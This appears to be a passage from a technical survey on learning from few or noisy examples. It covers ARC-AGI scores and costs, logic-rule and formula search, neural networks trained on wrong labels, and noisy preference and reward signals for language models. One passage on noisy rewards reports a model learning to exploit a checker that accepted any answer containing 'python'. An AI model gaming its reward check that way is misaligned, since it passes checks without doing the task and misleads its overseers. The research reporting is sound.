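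Three pairs can be enough because each output contains far more information than a yes/no label. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to color a 10 × 10 grid with ten colors, so an unrelated program will almost never match an output by chance. Programs that are nearly right are harder to rule out. "Move the blue shape" and "move the smallest shape" do the same thing if the blue shape is the smallest in every example, so the learner needs a bias to choose between them.

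In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt used a language model to write and refine thousands of programs per task. His method solved 43% of ARC-AGI-1 for $40,000, according to a table in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. Six months later, Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% for $2,900 by evolving programs that a model had written. Around then, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $4,500 per task. Vahdati and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% a year later for about $12 per task, though they attribute much of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel.

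ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules with more steps and more exceptions. People also find it harder. The average test-taker solved 60% of the tasks, but panels of people solved all of them. The table combines figures from Vahdati and colleagues with earlier ones from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
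| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| Late 2025 | NVARC, winner of the annual competition | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Poetiq's program refinement with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |

The drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, which Vahdati and colleagues took as a sign of fundamental limits on combining rules, has since almost disappeared. As of November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

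Scores in the annual competition have risen just as quickly under much tighter limits, since entries must run offline on hardware that the organizers provide. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the hidden tasks rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In this entry, several copies of a language model independently write and test programs, and another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry ran for twelve hours on four graphics processors, or about twelve processor-minutes for each of the 240 test tasks.

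ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed examples with games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, so it chooses its own examples, and its score depends on how few actions it needs. R&D World cites an early ranking with a top score of 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that model under the standard test conditions. The model's best score was 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, and one such run took 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person. According to Faisal, the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% under the standard conditions and 100% with the software.

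A player that loses its earlier reasoning may have to work out again which rules it has excluded. Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3 therefore writes confirmed rules and failed hypotheses to files. Another program, listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, must check that a proposed rule reproduces everything recorded so far before it may use another move.

More computation can also save moves and sometimes money. Under the standard conditions, running the whole test with GPT-6 Astra cost $49,791 with reasoning turned off and $26,098 with maximum reasoning, which also raised the score from 35.2% to 62.7%. People were still much cheaper, at about $13 per game. Because these games follow fixed rules without random errors, even a perfect score would be little evidence that a system can learn from wrong labels.

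### Logical rules from noisy examples

*Inductive logic programming* learns rules from facts about how things are related. Given a list of who is whose parent and some examples of grandparents, it might learn "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y". With ten relations and three variables, each condition can take 90 forms, so there are 8,100 ways to write two conditions in order and about 66 million ways to write four.

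If the labels are correct, the learner can eliminate a large part of this space after one rule fails. Adding conditions to a rule never makes it cover more examples. So if a rule misses a positive example, every rule that adds conditions to it will miss that example too, and the learner can skip them. With noisy labels, the missed example may be mislabeled, and skipping those rules could discard the target.

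Céline Hocquette and colleagues introduced a method in 2024 that scores rules by description length instead. In its simplest form, the score is the number of conditions and conclusions in the rules plus the number of examples they get wrong, and the method picks the rules with the lowest total. The grandparent rule has one conclusion and two conditions, so if five labels are wrong, its total is eight. Adding a rule with one conclusion and one condition to fit a single bad label adds two to the total and removes only one error, which raises the total to nine.

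The learner can still skip parts of the space, but it needs more evidence to do so. If the best total so far is eight, it can drop all extensions of a rule only once that rule misses about eight positive examples, instead of one. Hocquette and colleagues found that their method could predict better than earlier ones in areas such as drug design and game playing, and that it handled moderate noise.

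### Formulas from noisy measurements

*Symbolic regression* searches for a formula that fits numerical data. Unlike ordinary regression, it must find the form of the equation as well as the constants. Marco Virgolin and Solon Pissis proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard. It is hard even with a single example and formulas that can only add inputs together, using each input any number of times. If the inputs are 6, 10 and 15, such a formula can produce 31 (6 + 10 + 15) but not 29. With many large numbers, deciding whether a suitable sum exists is a version of Subset Sum, which is NP-hard.

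In 2020, Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark tested their program AI Feynman on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Without noise, it recovered all 100, while the best software then available recovered 71. They then added random errors to the equations' outputs. The program still recovered most of the equations when the errors were 0.01% of the typical output, but only about half when they were 1%.

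Small errors matter so much because different formulas can give almost the same values over the range of the data. At x = 0.5, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by about 0.00026. A single measurement with an error of 0.0001 will usually distinguish them. With an error of 0.01, distinguishing them takes on the order of 1,500 measurements, because the number needed grows with the square of the error. The simpler formula may still predict well within the range of the data, but finding the underlying law, or predicting what happens at x = 5, requires the right one.

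In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that their program rediscovers known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy data. The program searches for the formula that compresses the data best and uses no neural network.

### Who pays for the prior

A learned prior reduces the computation needed for each new search, but training it also takes computation. In the example with 50 primitives, enumeration without a prior tests about 8 billion programs on average. If training a prior takes as much computation as a trillion tests, the savings offset the training after about 130 tasks, and every later task takes very little computation. Total computation falls as long as the later tasks resemble the ones in training.

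Results on ARC-AGI give some idea of how much a prior contributes. CompressARC starts with no training and fits a tiny network to each puzzle separately. According to Vahdati and colleagues, it solves 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on about a thousand puzzles. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. NVARC needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Frieder's entry, which scored 87.22%, relies on a language model with 176 billion parameters. The competition's twelve-hour limit doesn't include the time spent training that model.

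People can also build a prior by hand. Case and Danger gave their program rules for detecting shapes, symmetries and similar features, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task. That price doesn't include the programmers' work in building the prior.

These systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prior, but it is consistent with the calculated size of the search. A prior that shortens a program's description from 34 bits to 6 supplies 28 bits that the new examples don't have to provide and the search doesn't have to find. Those bits can come from earlier tasks only if the tasks have something in common.

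Learning from earlier tasks doesn't work when each task has a random secret, because the tasks have too little in common. Breaking a million 128-bit keys reveals nothing about the next one if every key is chosen independently. The same is true of the noisy parity problem and of Abbadingo, whose organizers chose random automata partly because they have no short description. Practice on old automata might teach a learner a better order for its merges, but it can't reveal any of the 542 bits that distinguish the next 64-state automaton from the others.

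## Neural networks trained on wrong labels

People routinely train large neural networks on data with many wrong labels, and the networks often work well. By contrast, state merging fails when a tenth of the labels are wrong, and no efficient learner can guarantee even a rough fit for halfspaces under unrestricted noise. For neural networks, the harm depends less on the number of wrong labels than on whether the errors follow a pattern the network can learn.

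### Fitting random labels

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photos in ten classes, such as "cat" and "truck". In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced its labels with random ones, so that there was no rule left to find, and trained standard image networks with the same settings they used for the true labels. One network with 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training images with either set of labels. On new images, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about chance, after training on the random ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million photos in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

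The VC dimension can't explain the good result on true labels. A network that can fit nearly any labeling of 50,000 images behaves like a hypothesis space with a VC dimension of about 50,000. Ignoring constants, the bound requires about 500,000 examples for an error of 10%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if training could reach only a small set of simple rules, the network should have failed to fit the random labels.

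Zhang and colleagues also tested *regularization*, techniques meant to discourage memorizing, such as a penalty on large weights. Turning off two of these techniques lowered the network's accuracy on new images only from 89.05% to 85.75%, so most of its inductive bias must come from elsewhere.

Later theory considers the trained network and the data as well as the architecture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes bounds that depend on how far training moves the weights from a prior chosen in advance. These bounds have given meaningful guarantees for networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network can also learn something about images from random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training first on random labels sometimes helps a network learn real ones afterwards, and sometimes hurts because its later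 layers have become too specialized.

### Patterns before exceptions

Networks tend to learn the regular patterns in the data first. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network memorized the random labels.

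They also trained 100 networks, each from a different random starting point, for one pass through the data. With real images, almost all the networks got many of the same examples right or wrong. When random pixels replaced the images, the examples differed in difficulty no more than would be expected by chance. *Dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, slowed memorization of random labels but had little effect on learning from real ones.

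*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, finds that later studies support this order of learning and gives a reason for it. Correctly labeled images of cats share features, so they push the weights in similar directions. Images with random labels push the weights in conflicting directions, and their effects largely cancel until the network has learned the common patterns. A simple remedy is therefore to stop training when accuracy on held-out data peaks, if the held-out labels are reliable.

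### A hundred random labels for each correct one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added increasing numbers of images with random labels. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a network classified 91% of new MNIST digits correctly. Since a random label is right one time in ten, 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. On CIFAR-10, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one.

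The networks needed far more data to do this. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, they needed 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each, and 10,000 with fifty. The total number of examples therefore rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The 1/(1−2η)² law for two classes predicts a similar increase. With α random labels for each correct one, 1−2η equals 1/(1+α), so going from α = 10 to α = 50 should multiply the number of examples by (51/11)², or about 21.

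Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others. The networks still did well as long as the correct label for each class was at least slightly more common than any wrong one. In each of these experiments, all images of the same class had the same chance of getting a wrong label.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later proved a matching result in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. If there are K classes and all wrong labels are equally likely, certain networks trained without any correction for the noise approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, provided the noise rate is below (K−1)/K. For ten classes the limit is 90%, and Rolnick's hardest MNIST data had 89% wrong labels. The proof does not cover noise that depends on the image.

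### Errors that more data cannot outvote

Suppose a collection contains 101 photos of each of ten dog breeds and ten cat breeds, and a learner classifies each breed as "dog" or "cat" by a majority vote of the labels on its photos. If noise flips 30% of the 2,020 labels at random, about 606 are wrong. The probability that most of a given breed's labels are wrong is only about 1 in 77,000, and it falls as the number of photos per breed grows.

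Now suppose the only errors are that people label every Pomeranian, a small fluffy dog, as a cat. This makes 101 labels wrong, or 5%, but the learner gets every Pomeranian wrong, however many photos it trains on. A test set with the same error hides the problem, because the learner matches every test label, while a perfect classifier would appear to be wrong on 5% of them.

Majority voting works only if the flip rate is below 1/2 within every group that the learner treats separately. A cruder learner that groups Pomeranians with four other small breeds would classify all five breeds correctly, because 404 of the 505 photos in the group are labeled "dog". A larger network can distinguish more groups, which also makes it better at learning the labelers' mistakes.

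### Wrong labels in standard test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such mistakes in ten widely used datasets. Their method, *confident learning*, works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier and use it to assign class probabilities to examples whose labels it did not see in training.
2. Compare these probabilities with the given labels to estimate how often each class receives each wrong label, and so what share of all labels is wrong.
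3. Flag that share of the examples, starting with those where another class most exceeds the given label in probability.

Five people then checked each flagged example. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. For QuickDraw, a set of 50 million sketches, people checked only a sample. The table shows some of the results.

| Test set | Flagged examples checked | Labels confirmed wrong | Estimated error rate |
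|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

On average across the ten datasets, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Correcting them did not change how models ranked on the full ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. On the mislabeled ImageNet images, though, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected labels less often.

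Later audits found much higher error rates in data for harder tasks. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) corrected 372 of the 600 training examples it checked from BIRD, a dataset that pairs English questions with database queries. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an error rate of about 20% for a widely used set of labels on the steps of mathematical solutions.

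### Correcting the loss

If we know how often noise turns each class into each other class, we can build this into training. Let $T_{ij}$ be the probability that an example of class i receives the label j, and let $p_i(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to class i for input x. The *forward correction* in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) compares the given label ỹ with the labels the network would expect after noise:

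$$\text{loss} = -\log \sum_i p_i(x)\,T_{i\tilde y}.$$

Correcting the loss can succeed where majority voting fails. Suppose a random 60% of dog photos are labeled "cat" and every cat photo is labeled correctly. Most photos of any dog breed then have the wrong label. But if 40% of a breed's photos are labeled "dog", the corrected loss is lowest when the network assigns every photo of that breed a 100% probability of being a dog.

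The *backward correction* multiplies the losses by the inverse of T instead. For two classes with flip rate η, the corrected loss for a label y is

$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(y)-\eta\,\ell(\bar y)}{1-2\eta},$$

where ȳ is the opposite label and ℓ is the ordinary loss. At η = 0.3, this is 1.75 times the loss for the given label minus 0.75 times the loss for the other. If the correct label has loss a and the wrong one b, the average over random flips is

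$$0.7(1.75a-0.75b)+0.3(1.75b-0.75a)=a,$$

which is the loss without noise. The large weights make individual losses more variable, however, and in the paper's experiments the forward correction worked better.

Both corrections need T. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), T is commonly estimated from the predictions of a network trained without correction. If that network has memorized its training labels, its predictions on those examples will match the labels, and the estimate will show no noise.

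Both also assume that every example in a class is equally likely to be mislabeled. In the Pomeranian case, the entry in T for dogs labeled "cat" would be one tenth. But every Pomeranian has that label, so the corrected loss is still lowest if the network classifies them as cats. Some methods estimate a different T for different inputs, but they need other evidence about which labels are correct.

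### Discarding or relabeling suspicious examples

Since networks learn patterns first, examples with a high loss early in training are more likely to be mislabeled, and a learner can discard them. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong. If 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones have a high loss, the learner discards 4,500 of each. The correctly labeled examples it discards are the unusual ones, which may be its only evidence about a rare group. This method also misses systematic errors. If Pomeranians are consistently labeled "cat", the network learns the pattern easily, and those examples soon have a low loss.

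Confident learning has the same weaknesses. It assumes that the error rate depends only on the true class. On average, only 51% of the labels it flagged in the ten test sets were wrong. The false alarms included a close-up of part of a sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside a plane.

Sometimes the data can't reveal which labels are wrong. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and noise flips 10% of the labels. If the only label we have favors B, it could be a flipped vote for A, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or a genuine vote for B, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The label is therefore genuine 69% of the time, even though it contradicts the majority. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proved that finding every flipped label among n comparisons, with one label for each, requires preferences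 to get closer to unanimous as n grows.

### Benign overfitting

A model can sometimes fit every wrong label and still predict well. Suppose each photo of a cat or dog has a unique barcode in one corner. A model can learn the general difference between cats and dogs and use the barcodes to memorize the wrong labels. New photos have different barcodes, so the memorized labels don't affect predictions for them. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives exact conditions for a similar effect in linear models. Roughly, the inputs must vary slightly in very many directions that hardly matter for prediction, where the model can fit the noise.

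*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) distinguishes three outcomes of overfitting as the amount of training data grows. Overfitting is *benign* if the error approaches the lowest possible, *catastrophic* if it approaches that of random guessing, and *tempered* if it settles somewhere in between. For example, if 30% of the training labels are randomly flipped, copying the label of the most similar training example gives the wrong answer about 30% of the time, however much data there is, so its overfitting is tempered.

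In an experiment with two classes of MNIST digits, a network was benign after one pass through the data but tempered when trained until it fitted every label. Zhang and colleagues also found that when their networks fitted every label, error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. Benign overfitting therefore explains only part of how networks tolerate noise, because stopping training before they memorize the noise also matters.

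### Preference labels for language models

Developers train language models on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) adjusts the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Luo and colleagues trained a model this way with the labels swapped in 10% to 30% of the pairs, and its quality fell steadily as that share grew.

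*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a robust version of DPO that uses the backward correction above, and puts most real noise rates between 5% and 20%. Luo and colleagues' own method gives each comparison a weight from 0, which reverses the label, to 1, which trusts it fully. Its win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%, and it beat DPO trained on the original labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which also corrects individual labels, outperformed the methods it was compared with at every flip rate from 5% to 30%.

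Errors that depend on the input can do less harm than random ones. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels marking which of two preferences is stronger. Flipping these labels at random lowered the trained model's win rate, but the method was robust when most flips fell on close calls, where an error matters less because the two preferences are nearly equal in strength.

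### Noisy rewards

Language models also learn from automatic checks. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program or another model gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. A checker may wrongly reject "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2", or accept a faulty program because the tests miss the fault.

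Experiments have given conflicting results on how much such errors matter. Lv, Xie and colleagues (*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, 2025) and Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) flipped rewards at random in mathematics and programming. Zhu and Kang instead used wrong reference answers, some from the model's own mistakes and some from human errors in BIRD. The table shows the drop in performance, in percentage points, compared with training on correct rewards. The tasks and measures differ, so only large differences between studies mean much.

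| Study | Error | Rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | All rewards for a question flipped | 40% | 3.8 |
| Plesner and colleagues | All rewards for a question flipped | 30% | 2.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Rewards for single answers flipped | 10% | 3.6 |
| Zhu and Kang | Model's own mistakes as reference answers | 10% | 1.5 |
| Zhu and Kang | Model's own mistakes as reference answers | 100% | 9.8 |
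| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in database queries | 62% | 5.7–12.1 |

Flipping all the rewards for a question reverses the update from that question. If this happens with probability p below 0.5, the average update keeps its direction but is only 1−2p times as large, or 40% as large at p = 0.3. This mostly makes training slower. At p = 0.5 the average update is zero, so the model has no signal to learn from.

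Plesner and colleagues found that flipping the reward for a single answer did more harm than Lv and colleagues had expected. One reason is that when a model gets all eight answers to a question right, flipping one reward makes that answer look much worse than the other seven, so training makes it less likely. Flipping all eight rewards leaves them equal, so nothing changes. The evidence is thin because Plesner and colleagues ran most of the comparisons between kinds of noise only once or twice.

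Wrong reference answers cause lasting damage because they stay the same on every training pass. When they come from the model's own mistakes, the model already tends to produce them. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model received 149% more reward on wrong references than on correct ones because it only had to repeat its errors. The forward correction didn't help at a noise rate of 50%, even when it was given the true rate. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker rejected correct answers because of their format.

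Errors do the most harm when a model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Training with this checker produced correct answers only 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% for training with a sound checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

Even random errors can substantially harm some models' performance. Gupta and Joshi report that random label flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points in one study. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the labels were flipped.

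### Gains without information

Some of the apparent tolerance may have little to do with learning from rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. They argue that a detail of the training algorithm strengthens habits the model already has, even when the rewards contain no information. Lv and colleagues likewise reached 70.21% on the same test by rewarding phrases such as "First I need to" without checking any answers.

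*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help even without contamination. Either way, a high score after noisy training doesn't prove that the model learned the right rule from the noisy rewards, because it may have known much of it already.

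### The conflict with the hardness results

The proofs that learning from noisy labels is hard are about predicting the labels of new examples. Zhang's networks memorized random labels, which a lookup table can do quickly, but then predicted new labels no better than chance, so they don't contradict the proofs. Rolnick's networks do seem to contradict them, because they predicted new labels well even though 89% of their training labels were wrong.

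The usual explanation for why neural networks can learn from wrong labels is that natural data contain simple statistical signals that the hard cases lack. Suppose a single feature of an image agrees with its label 60% of the time. After 30% of the labels are flipped at random, it agrees 54% of the time, and a learner can still detect the signal with a few hundred examples. Gradient training can start from many such weak signals and combine them. A parity on 100 random attributes has no such signal, even when the labels are correct.

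The experiments on memorizing fit this explanation. Arpit and colleagues found that real images contain patterns that networks pick up within one pass through the data, and concluded that how much a network memorizes depends on the data as well as on the architecture and training. But they compared real labels with random ones, which follow no rule, while the labels in the hard cases follow a rule that can't be detected from simple averages. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would label natural images by rules with weaker and weaker simple signals and measure when training fails.

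The reply also covers only some kinds of noise. Human errors in BIRD and a model's own mistakes produce training signals too, and a network learns from them as readily as from correct labels.
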